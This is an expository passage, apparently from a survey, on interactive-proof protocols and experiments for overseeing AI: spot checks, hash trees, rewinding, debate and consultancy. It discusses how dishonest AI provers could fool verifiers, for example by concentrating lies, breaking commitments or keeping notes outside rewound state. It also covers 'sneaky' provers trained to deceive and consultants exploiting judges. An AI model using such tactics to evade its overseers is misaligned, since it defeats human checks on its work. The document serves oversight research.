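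Robustness allows the verifier to rely on spot checks. In the simplest protocol, the prover sends a list of all 10,000 reviews with its verdict on each. The verifier runs the computation on this list, which takes machine time but no human time, and then asks a person about some randomly chosen reviews. If the claim is false but the list supports it, more than 1% of the verdicts are false. Each check misses them with probability below 99%, so 200 checks miss them all with probability of about 13%. In general, the verifier makes $2/\varepsilon$ checks, and a cheat escapes with probability at most

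$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le \frac{1}{e^2} \approx 0.135.$$

Three runs, 600 checks in all, reduce this to about one in 400. The number of checks depends only on $\varepsilon$, so 10 million reviews would also take 200 checks per run.

Without a prover, the verifier could estimate the proportion of favourable reviews by asking a person about 200 random ones. If 49% of all reviews are favourable, such a sample wrongly shows a favourable majority more than a third of the time. With the prover's list, the verifier only has to find one lie instead of estimating a proportion.

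### Committing to a list without sending it

If the list is long, the verifier may not have time to read it or run the computation on it. Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol for robust computations uses cryptography so that the verifier doesn't have to do either.

The prover has to fix its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check, or it could tell the truth wherever the verifier looks and lie elsewhere. It can fix them with a short message by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint such that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. The prover builds a hash tree by computing a fingerprint for each answer, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint, the root, is left. It sends the root to the verifier. To reveal an answer later, it sends the answer and the fingerprints that connect it to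 the root. For a list of 10,000 answers, this takes 14 fingerprints.

1. The verifier picks the hash function.
2. The prover runs the computation, records every question and answer, and sends the root of their hash tree.
3. The prover proves that it knows a list with this root, and that the computation asks exactly these questions and accepts when it receives these answers.
4. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
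5. The verifier checks the fingerprints and puts the same questions to a person. It accepts if every answer matches.

Step 3 uses Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol, in which the verifier's work hardly grows with the length of the computation. The prover has to show that it *knows* a suitable list, because showing only that one exists would mean little. There are far more possible lists than roots, so some list that makes the computation accept may well match the root by coincidence. Kilian's protocol guarantees that the prover knows such a list, because anyone who could restart a successful prover from the moment it sent the root could extract the whole list from its replies to different challenges. The prover must therefore have settled on a list before step 4, and the calculation about spot checks applies to that list.

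### Can the verifier rely on these checks?

The verifier has to know how robust the computation is, but it usually doesn't know how close the vote on the reviews is. If it assumes 1% robustness when 11 false answers are enough to change the result, its 200 checks miss all of them 80% of the time. When the computation is a count, the verifier can add a margin by asking the prover to show at least 5,101 favourable reviews. If the true number is 5,000 or less, at least 101 of the prover's answers must be false. But an honest prover can then no longer prove a majority of 5,050.

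The honest prover must also know every human answer, but a real AI can only predict them. If it predicts each answer correctly 99% of the time, it passes all 200 checks in only 13% of runs, about as often as the cheating prover does. With 99.9% accuracy, it passes in 82% of runs. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but would then need more checks or a more robust computation.

The hash tree also limits the guarantee to provers that run in polynomial time. An AI that could find many texts with the same fingerprint might commit to one list and reveal entries from another, so that every answer the verifier checked was true. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should depend on cryptographic assumptions. They point to results found by AI, still under review, that would weaken a different cryptographic assumption if correct.

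Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against any prover, however powerful. These replace the hash tree with an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few entries of a long list and almost certainly rejects if the list is far from every acceptable one. When the claim is false and the computation is robust, the true list of human answers is far from every list that would make the computation accept.

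The verifier has no trustworthy copy of the true list, so it asks the prover for the entries it needs and checks them by putting the same questions to a person. It uses the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues to check that the computation would really query those entries.

That last check fails when later questions depend on earlier human answers, because the layer-by-layer protocol can't handle an oracle. For this case, Chen and colleagues divide the questions into $d$ levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels, and run a proof of proximity for each level. The prover also sends a checksum of every level at the start, which prevents it from switching to a slightly different list between levels.

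The table compares the four protocols for a computation with $\ell$ human judgements, an input of length $n$ and a circuit of $D$ layers. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, except in the last row's number of rounds.

| Protocol | Sound against | Verifier's time | Human answers | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | Any prover | $\varepsilon\ell D+1/\varepsilon+n$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $D$ |
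| Robust, questions depend on answers | Any prover | $d(\varepsilon\ell D+1/\varepsilon+n)$ | $d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ |
| Robust, with a hash tree | Polynomial-time provers | $1/\varepsilon+n$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | $n$ | 1 | $\log n$ |

Soundness against any prover can cancel the savings in machine time. With 100 million judgements, 100 layers and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the term $\varepsilon\ell D$ is 100 million, so the verifier might as well read the whole list. It could reduce the term to 100,000 by treating the computation as less robust than it is and using $\varepsilon = 1/100{,}000$, but it would then need about 100,000 human answers instead of about 100. If human time is the main constraint, it is hard to improve on the simplest protocol, in which the verifier reads the whole list and makes spot checks. This protocol needs no cryptography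 and is sound against any prover.

### One question to a low-degree oracle

Chen and colleagues' remaining protocol doesn't require robustness, but it assumes that the oracle $O$ is a low-degree polynomial and that the verifier can ask for its value at any number. The prover describes its list with two polynomials, $G$ and $F$, where $G(i)$ is the $i$-th question and $F(i)$ is its answer. If the answers are right, $F(z)=O(G(z))$ at every number $z$.

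Suppose there are three reviews, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and only review 1 is favourable. The polynomial $O(z)=2z-z^2$ gives the right answers 0, 1 and 0. A computation asks about reviews 0 and 1, in that order, and accepts if both are favourable. The questions follow $G(z)=z-1$, and the true answers follow

$$F(z)=O(z-1)=-z^2+4z-3,$$

which is 0 at $z=1$ and 1 at $z=2$. A cheat needs both answers to be 1, so it uses the constant polynomial 1 for $F$.

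1. The prover commits to $G$ and $F$. A polynomial commitment works much like a hash tree, but lets the prover reveal the polynomial's value at any number.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The cheat passes this step.
3. The verifier, working modulo 101, draws the random number 10.
4. The prover reveals that $G(10)=9$ and $F(10)=1$, and proves that both values match its commitments.
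5. The verifier asks the oracle for its value at 9. The answer is $18-81=-63$, which is 38 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects.

The cheat's polynomial agrees with the true one only at $z=2$, and no false polynomial of degree 2 can agree with the true one at more than two numbers. In general, the degree of $F$ is at most the number of questions times the degree of the oracle. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a 128-bit prime, a false $F$ passes the check with probability below one in $10^{30}$, provided the prover can't break the commitment. One question to the oracle is enough even if the outcome depends on a single judgement.

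But that one question is about review number 9, and only three reviews exist. As in algebrization, the verifier needs values that no person can supply.

Low degree is little evidence that the judgements are regular. With one variable for each bit of the question, even a capricious lawyer's answers have an extension of degree at most 1 in each variable. With a single variable, however, low degree is very restrictive for yes-or-no answers. A polynomial that is 0 or 1 on each of a million reviews takes one of these values at least 500,000 times, so its degree is at least 500,000 unless every review gets the same verdict.

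Chen and colleagues suggest databases, including the web, as possible oracles of this kind. Someone the verifier trusts would have to process the whole database to answer its one question. They also see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn, and leave open which broader classes of learnable oracles would work. If such a model stood in for a person, the protocol would prove what follows from the model's judgements. The verifier would still need evidence that the person agrees with those judgements.

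### The misplaced comma

Now suppose the contract with 10,000 passages contains one misplaced comma, which 200 random checks would probably miss. Changing the verdict on that passage changes the verdict on the contract, so the computation is $\varepsilon$-robust only for $\varepsilon$ below 1/10,000. The protocol would then make more than 20,000 checks, which is more than twice the number of passages.

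In a debate, Bob only has to examine 10,000 passages, which an AI can do, and name the one with the comma. The judge then asks the lawyer about that passage alone.

Chen and colleagues take contract drafting as their opening example, following Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but their spot-check protocols suit tasks where a few flawed passages are acceptable. The protocols could give the verifier good evidence that fewer than 1% of the passages are flawed, which is useful for a long report but not for a contract in which any flaw may be expensive.

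Chen and colleagues expect that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, can make many tasks robust. This protects against scattered human mistakes, but it doesn't help with the comma, because a dishonest prover can put all its lies in one place. If 101 people judge each of the 10,000 passages, the prover only has to falsify 51 of the 1,010,000 answers to hide the comma. That is 0.005% of the total, so the protocol would need about 40,000 checks.

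Larger questions make the computation more robust, but they don't reduce the reading. Suppose each question asks whether a random half of the contract contains a mistake, and the computation rejects the contract if at least a quarter of the answers are "yes". One bad comma makes about half the answers "yes", so the prover has to falsify about a quarter of all the answers. Eight checks are then enough, but each requires someone to read 5,000 passages, for a total of 40,000, which is four times the length of the contract.

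The basic form of debate doesn't need robustness, but the version for uncertain judgements needs the Lipschitz condition, which also fails badly when every passage must be right.

### Is human judgement robust?

Chen and colleagues consider it natural to assume robustness when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every one of their answers being right isn't very meaningful. This is a good argument for designing evaluations that a few errors can't overturn, but it doesn't make existing tasks robust. For example, a contract with a bad comma is still bad even if lawyers sometimes overlook commas.

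Robustness depends on how the task combines the judgements. Ratings, averages and majority votes are robust as long as the result isn't close. Requirements that fail if even one thing is wrong aren't robust, and many safety requirements are like this. Guan and colleagues give the example of an AI that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. A single e-mail could prove a violation, and 200 random checks would probably miss it.

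Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. They also ask for a theoretical model of how redundancy produces robustness, and for other natural assumptions under which a single prover would suffice.

### Rewinding and signatures

Guan and colleagues have built a protocol for robust computations that doesn't need a hash tree, because the verifier can save and restore the AI prover's state. The prover computes an encoded version of its list, including the intermediate results of the computation, but doesn't send it. The verifier then saves a snapshot of the prover and restores it before asking for another entry. The prover can't adapt one answer to the other questions, so it can do no better than if it had written the list down. Cross-examination in debate uses separate copies of a debater for the same reason.

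The protocol is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, as long as the verifier can rewind them. It fails if a prover can keep notes somewhere the verifier doesn't restore, such as on another computer. Once the verifier has read the circuit in advance, its running time grows with the length of the input and output and with $1/\varepsilon$, but no longer with the size of the computation.

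Guan and colleagues also tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a program that guesses a digit from six visible pixels. The computation queried this program on up to 67 million random sets of pixels from one picture and took a majority vote. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. Verification became faster than direct evaluation when the vote reached about seven million queries, and took an eighth of the time for the largest vote. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

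The small number of questions suggests that these votes were very lopsided. For 76 checks to bring the error down to one in a trillion, a cheating prover would have to falsify about 30% of the answers. A 1%-robust computation would need about 2,800 checks for the same error. The experiment shows that the protocol can run efficiently, but it doesn't show whether practical tasks are robust enough.

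*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) handles computations that aren't robust by assuming that the oracle signs each answer with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. A single prover can then prove that it holds signed answers to every query the computation makes, and that the computation accepts given those answers. The verifier only has to trust the signer and the cryptography. This works for the contract too, because the prover can't get a signed approval of the passage with the bad comma.

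The lawyer, however, must judge and sign all 10,000 passages, because the AI can't sign its own predictions of what the lawyer would say. Signatures therefore save the verifier from repeating the checks but don't reduce the human work of judging. They are more useful when the oracle is a laboratory or database that can sign its results easily, or when several verifiers can reuse the same signed judgements.

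Chen and colleagues' last open question is about tasks that people don't know how to do. In their model, the verifier has a description of the computation and is only too weak to run it. For the contract, the description is to ask about each passage and reject if any is wrong. People can't write such a description if they don't know which questions would settle the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debates similarly require the debaters to produce reasoning that people could verify with enough careful analysis.

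## What has been found when neural networks play these roles?

Neural networks can already convince fixed verifiers of many true claims, and debates between them have often made judges more accurate. When people write the verifier by hand, a theorem guarantees its soundness against any prover, so experiments only have to measure completeness. No such theorem exists when the verifier or judge is a person or another network, so experiments can only show how often particular opponents fooled it.

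### Models that prove their answers

A model that scores 90% on algebra tests may still be wrong about the question a student has just asked. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a model to give an answer and then prove it to a hand-written verifier. The model's verifiability is the share of questions on which the verifier accepts its answer. The verifier's soundness limits the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and this limit holds for every question, not just on average. If the limit is 1% and the model's verifiability is 96%, the model must be right on at least 95% of questions.

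"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" proposes two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates recorded conversations in which the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model interacts with the verifier and is rewarded when the verifier accepts.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove the result. According to PaperNotes' summary of the paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a model trained on annotated transcripts reached a verifiability of 96%.

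The greatest common divisor is an easy test case because it has a short certificate. To show that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, a prover can point out that 6 divides both numbers and that

$$6 = 3\cdot 30 - 2\cdot 42.$$

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the right-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A verifier could also compute the answer quickly without help. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn the honest prover's role, but not that a weak verifier can use the network to settle questions the verifier couldn't settle alone.

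According to Amit and colleagues, developers have since widely adopted the second method, mostly in a version called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This training doesn't by itself make the model's answers trustworthy. Users get a soundness guarantee only if the checker is sound and they run it on the answer they receive.

### Mathematics checked in Lean

People already check new mathematics written by AI with a fixed verifier such as Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a manuscript that OpenAI released in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The manuscript claims that solutions can blow up in finite time, and OpenAI also published a version of the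 proof for Lean to check.

Shu and colleagues cite another OpenAI manuscript, on how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, as an example of a proof that human experts checked instead of a program. Nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, published remarks on it. Experts who check an ordinary manuscript have to follow the argument themselves and may overlook a mistake. If the proof is written in Lean, they can leave checking the steps to the program.

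Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a formal theorem may not match the original informal claim. Lean can't judge whether the two match, so a person still has to, but this judgement concerns the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

Lean checking corresponds to NP rather than IP, because the AI submits one fixed proof and the verifier uses no randomness to check it. Apart from bugs in Lean, even a very capable and dishonest AI can't get a false theorem accepted, since a false theorem has no valid proof. But the whole proof has to be written out, and for many problems in PSPACE, nobody knows a certificate short enough to write down. The verifier then needs random challenges.

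### Language models in real interactive proofs

Shu and colleagues tested whether language models can answer such challenges. Their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 cases, 40 of which use interactive protocols. The protocols include sum-check, the layer-by-layer protocol for circuits, a Shamir-style protocol for quantified Boolean formulas, and the game in which a prover must say which of two maps the verifier shuffled. The other 60 cases use fixed certificates or existing tools, namely Lean, Dafny (which checks computer programs), and DRAT (a format for proofs that a logical formula can't be satisfied).

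Each model can write and run code. It has ten minutes and one attempt to convince a verifier that runs as a separate program. These are the numbers of cases solved by some of the models:

| Model | Certificates (36) | Interactive proofs (40) | Lean, Dafny, DRAT (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 |
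| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 |

Every claim in the benchmark is true, so the scores measure completeness. Soundness follows from the mathematics of the protocols. In the interactive cases, the verifier has less than a one in eight million chance of accepting a false claim, and for quantified formulas the chance is below one in 500 trillion.

An honest prover could have succeeded every time in five of the six interactive families, so failures there weren't due to unlucky coin tosses. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 16 interactive cases. In seven, it made practical errors, such as sending malformed messages or losing track of the protocol. In eight, it found the right method but didn't complete the proof. Some cases had both problems.

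Advice helped a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Terra. Of the 40 interactive cases, it solved 9 without advice, 14 with advice such as to record the verifier's messages and leave time for the final submission, and 22 when told how the particular problem was constructed and what strategy to use.

The cases are easier than the worst problems in PSPACE. Each has a hidden structure, and using that structure, a model can solve the case in ten minutes. A high score therefore wouldn't mean that a model could prove arbitrary formulas with hundreds of variables.

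Shu and colleagues also propose a version in which the model tries to prove both a claim and its opposite, and scores a point if the verifier accepts exactly one. Nobody would need to know the right answer in advance, so the benchmark could include open problems, such as whether a particular kind of network with 99 points exists.

### When the verifier also has to learn

For many tasks, nobody can write the verifier by hand. For example, a programmer may describe the software they want in ordinary language, without a formal specification to check it against. One response is to train a neural network as the verifier.

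In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong ones that would fool it. During training, the helpful provers became more accurate and the verifiers became harder to fool.

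People with limited time then judged the solutions. As training went on, they became better at judging the helpful provers' solutions but less likely to catch the sneaky provers' false ones. Unlike the fixed verifier in an interactive proof, these verifiers have no proven limit on how often a liar can fool them.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out a theoretical weakness in the kind of game that Kirchner and colleagues used. The prover sends one message and the verifier decides, so the game corresponds to NP. Hammond and Adam-Day also prove that the game's equilibria, the outcomes training aims for, aren't always valid proof systems, and that some valid proof systems aren't equilibria.

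Their own single-prover game lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds. The verifier tries to decide correctly, while the prover tries to get every claim accepted, true or false. They prove that, when a valid proof system exists, the prover and verifier form one exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover then chooses its best response. This matches the order in the definition of soundness.

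This equilibrium is hard to find. The verifier has to do well on the worst input, but it trains on only a sample of inputs, and ordinary training minimizes the average error. The prover also has to find its best response each time the verifier changes. Hammond and Adam-Day describe training methods for both problems, but their experiments mostly use simpler methods, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained verifiers are sound.

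### Single provers and debaters in the same experiment

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols on the same tasks, including a single message from one prover, a conversation with one prover, questions to two provers on the same side who couldn't talk to each other, and debate.

In the first task, a verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same apart from the names of their points. Hammond and Adam-Day limited the verifier's abilities so that it couldn't reliably do this alone. When it could question a single prover, the verifier learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. The other protocols brought no improvement.

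The researchers attribute the single prover's advantage to the simplicity of the task. The verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can supply a similar point, the networks are probably the same. A verifier that only receives a message can't ask this question, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers or debaters. The advantage may therefore be due more to how easy the protocol was to learn than to its power. In theory, proving that two networks match doesn't require interaction, because a complete list of matching points is a certificate.

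The experiment shows that interaction can help a weak verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day varied the verifier's size and compared a trained prover with one that sent random messages. The trained prover helped verifiers most when they were too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to learn what to ask.

The second task was to decide whether a Python program matched a description in ordinary language. The programs came from pairs of correct solutions to programming problems, and a language model inserted a subtle bug into one solution in each pair. Half of the bugs changed no more than about seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and debaters, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini played the verifier. Both models went through eight rounds of training.

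Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The single prover and the pair of provers improved accuracy most, by around 11%. Debate gained less, partly because its verifier rejected too many correct programs. Training made this worse because it used only conversations in which the verifier had decided correctly, so a verifier that rarely accepted programs had few examples of correct acceptance to learn from.

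The researchers then replaced the verifier's decision with the right answer in some of the conversations. This greatly raised the accuracy of the verifier trained alone. The effect on the protocols' average accuracy was small and mixed, but they all improved on the hardest programs, where debate did particularly well. The protocols' ranking can therefore depend on training details unrelated to their theoretical power.

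"Hardest" here means programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts. This is a much weaker test than soundness. If the prover fooled the verifier about a program 90% of the time, the verifier would still have about a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, in which case the program wouldn't count as a failure. Soundness would also have to hold for other provers, including ones nobody has trained yet. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety.

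### Debates between language models

Most experiments on debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) and *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) both make this comparison.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) summarizes two studies. Khan and colleagues found that debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and that its advantage grew with the debaters' ability, although the trend was unclear for the strongest models. Kenton and colleagues found similar results for reading comprehension but couldn't reproduce them on other kinds of task. Hammond and Adam-Day add that Kenton and colleagues' debates were only slightly better than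 letting the judge answer alone.

Khan, Kenton and their colleagues used existing models without training them to debate. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters, using questions about short stories. The debaters could read the stories, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts.

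Training rewarded a debater according to the judge's confidence in its side, without using the right answers. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no clear change in accuracy. These results support Irving and colleagues' hope that competition can favour the truth even when the trainers don't know the answer, although the gain in accuracy was small.

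Arnesen and colleagues also tested why debate helps:

| What the judge considers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side only | 68% |
| Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both sides together, without replies | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Verdicts were nine percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and seven of those points came from hearing both sides. Debates in which each side gave only one speech, and so could not reply, produced verdicts as accurate as debates with two speeches each, so the replies seem to have added very little.

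In the theorem about debate, however, Bob can refute a false claim only because he replies to Alice. These experiments test whether competition makes debaters present more useful evidence, but they hardly test whether a debater can lead the judge to a flaw step by step. They also put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding the story from it, while the theorem concerns a judge with too little computing time.

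Competition did change how the models argued. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though their results varied a lot, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge much better than the consultants' did, which suggests the consultants had learned to exploit the judge they trained with.

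Later experiments have confirmed debate's advantage over consultancy for human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy about claims on COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate again helped the human judges, but with consultancy their accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

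The results for AI judges are less consistent. In one comparison from the same 2026 paper, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate, but it covers only fields where answers can be verified.

### Why consultancy does not test interactive proofs

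Consultancy resembles an interactive proof because a single strong AI tries to convince a weaker judge. But we can't infer from debate's advantage over consultancy whether debate is better than an interactive proof, because the consultant's judge has none of the verifier's protection against a dishonest prover.

In an interactive proof, the verifier makes checks that the prover can't predict, and each check has a known chance of exposing a lie. In the consultancies of Arnesen and colleagues, the judge asked no questions. Other versions of consultancy, including the one in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), allow questions, but the judge asks whatever seems useful and then decides whether the answers are convincing. No theorem limits how often a clever consultant can get the judge to accept a false answer.

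*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with more capable consultants and became less accurate as a result.

Consultancy can also make a single AI look worse than it would be in practice. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only half the time. If the AI chose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would be too. But this accuracy would depend entirely on the AI's honesty and ability, so it still wouldn't amount to soundness.

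Zhang and colleagues show how a person could question a single AI and bound the chance of error. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 of its requirements. In a consultancy, the organizer would ask the AI to explain why and judge the explanation. In their protocol, the organizer picks a requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. If at least one requirement isn't met, each check has at least a 5% chance of finding the problem, whatever the AI says. The chance that a false claim passes 60 independent checks is below 5%.

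The organizer accepts after enough successful checks and rejects after the first failure. The AI's explanations may help the organizer decide what else to look at, but they don't count as evidence.

More checks aren't always better, because people make mistakes. If the organizer wrongly finds a problem in 1% of checks, a correct schedule passes all 60 only 55% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds on both kinds of error, but anyone applying them has to supply the chance that a check misses a false claim and the chance that the person does the check incorrectly.

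Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model played the verifier on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. These simulations don't test the theorem, because nobody knows how likely a language model's questions are to expose a false answer. Researchers would need random checks with a known chance of exposing a lie before they could fairly compare debate with interactive proofs on such questions.
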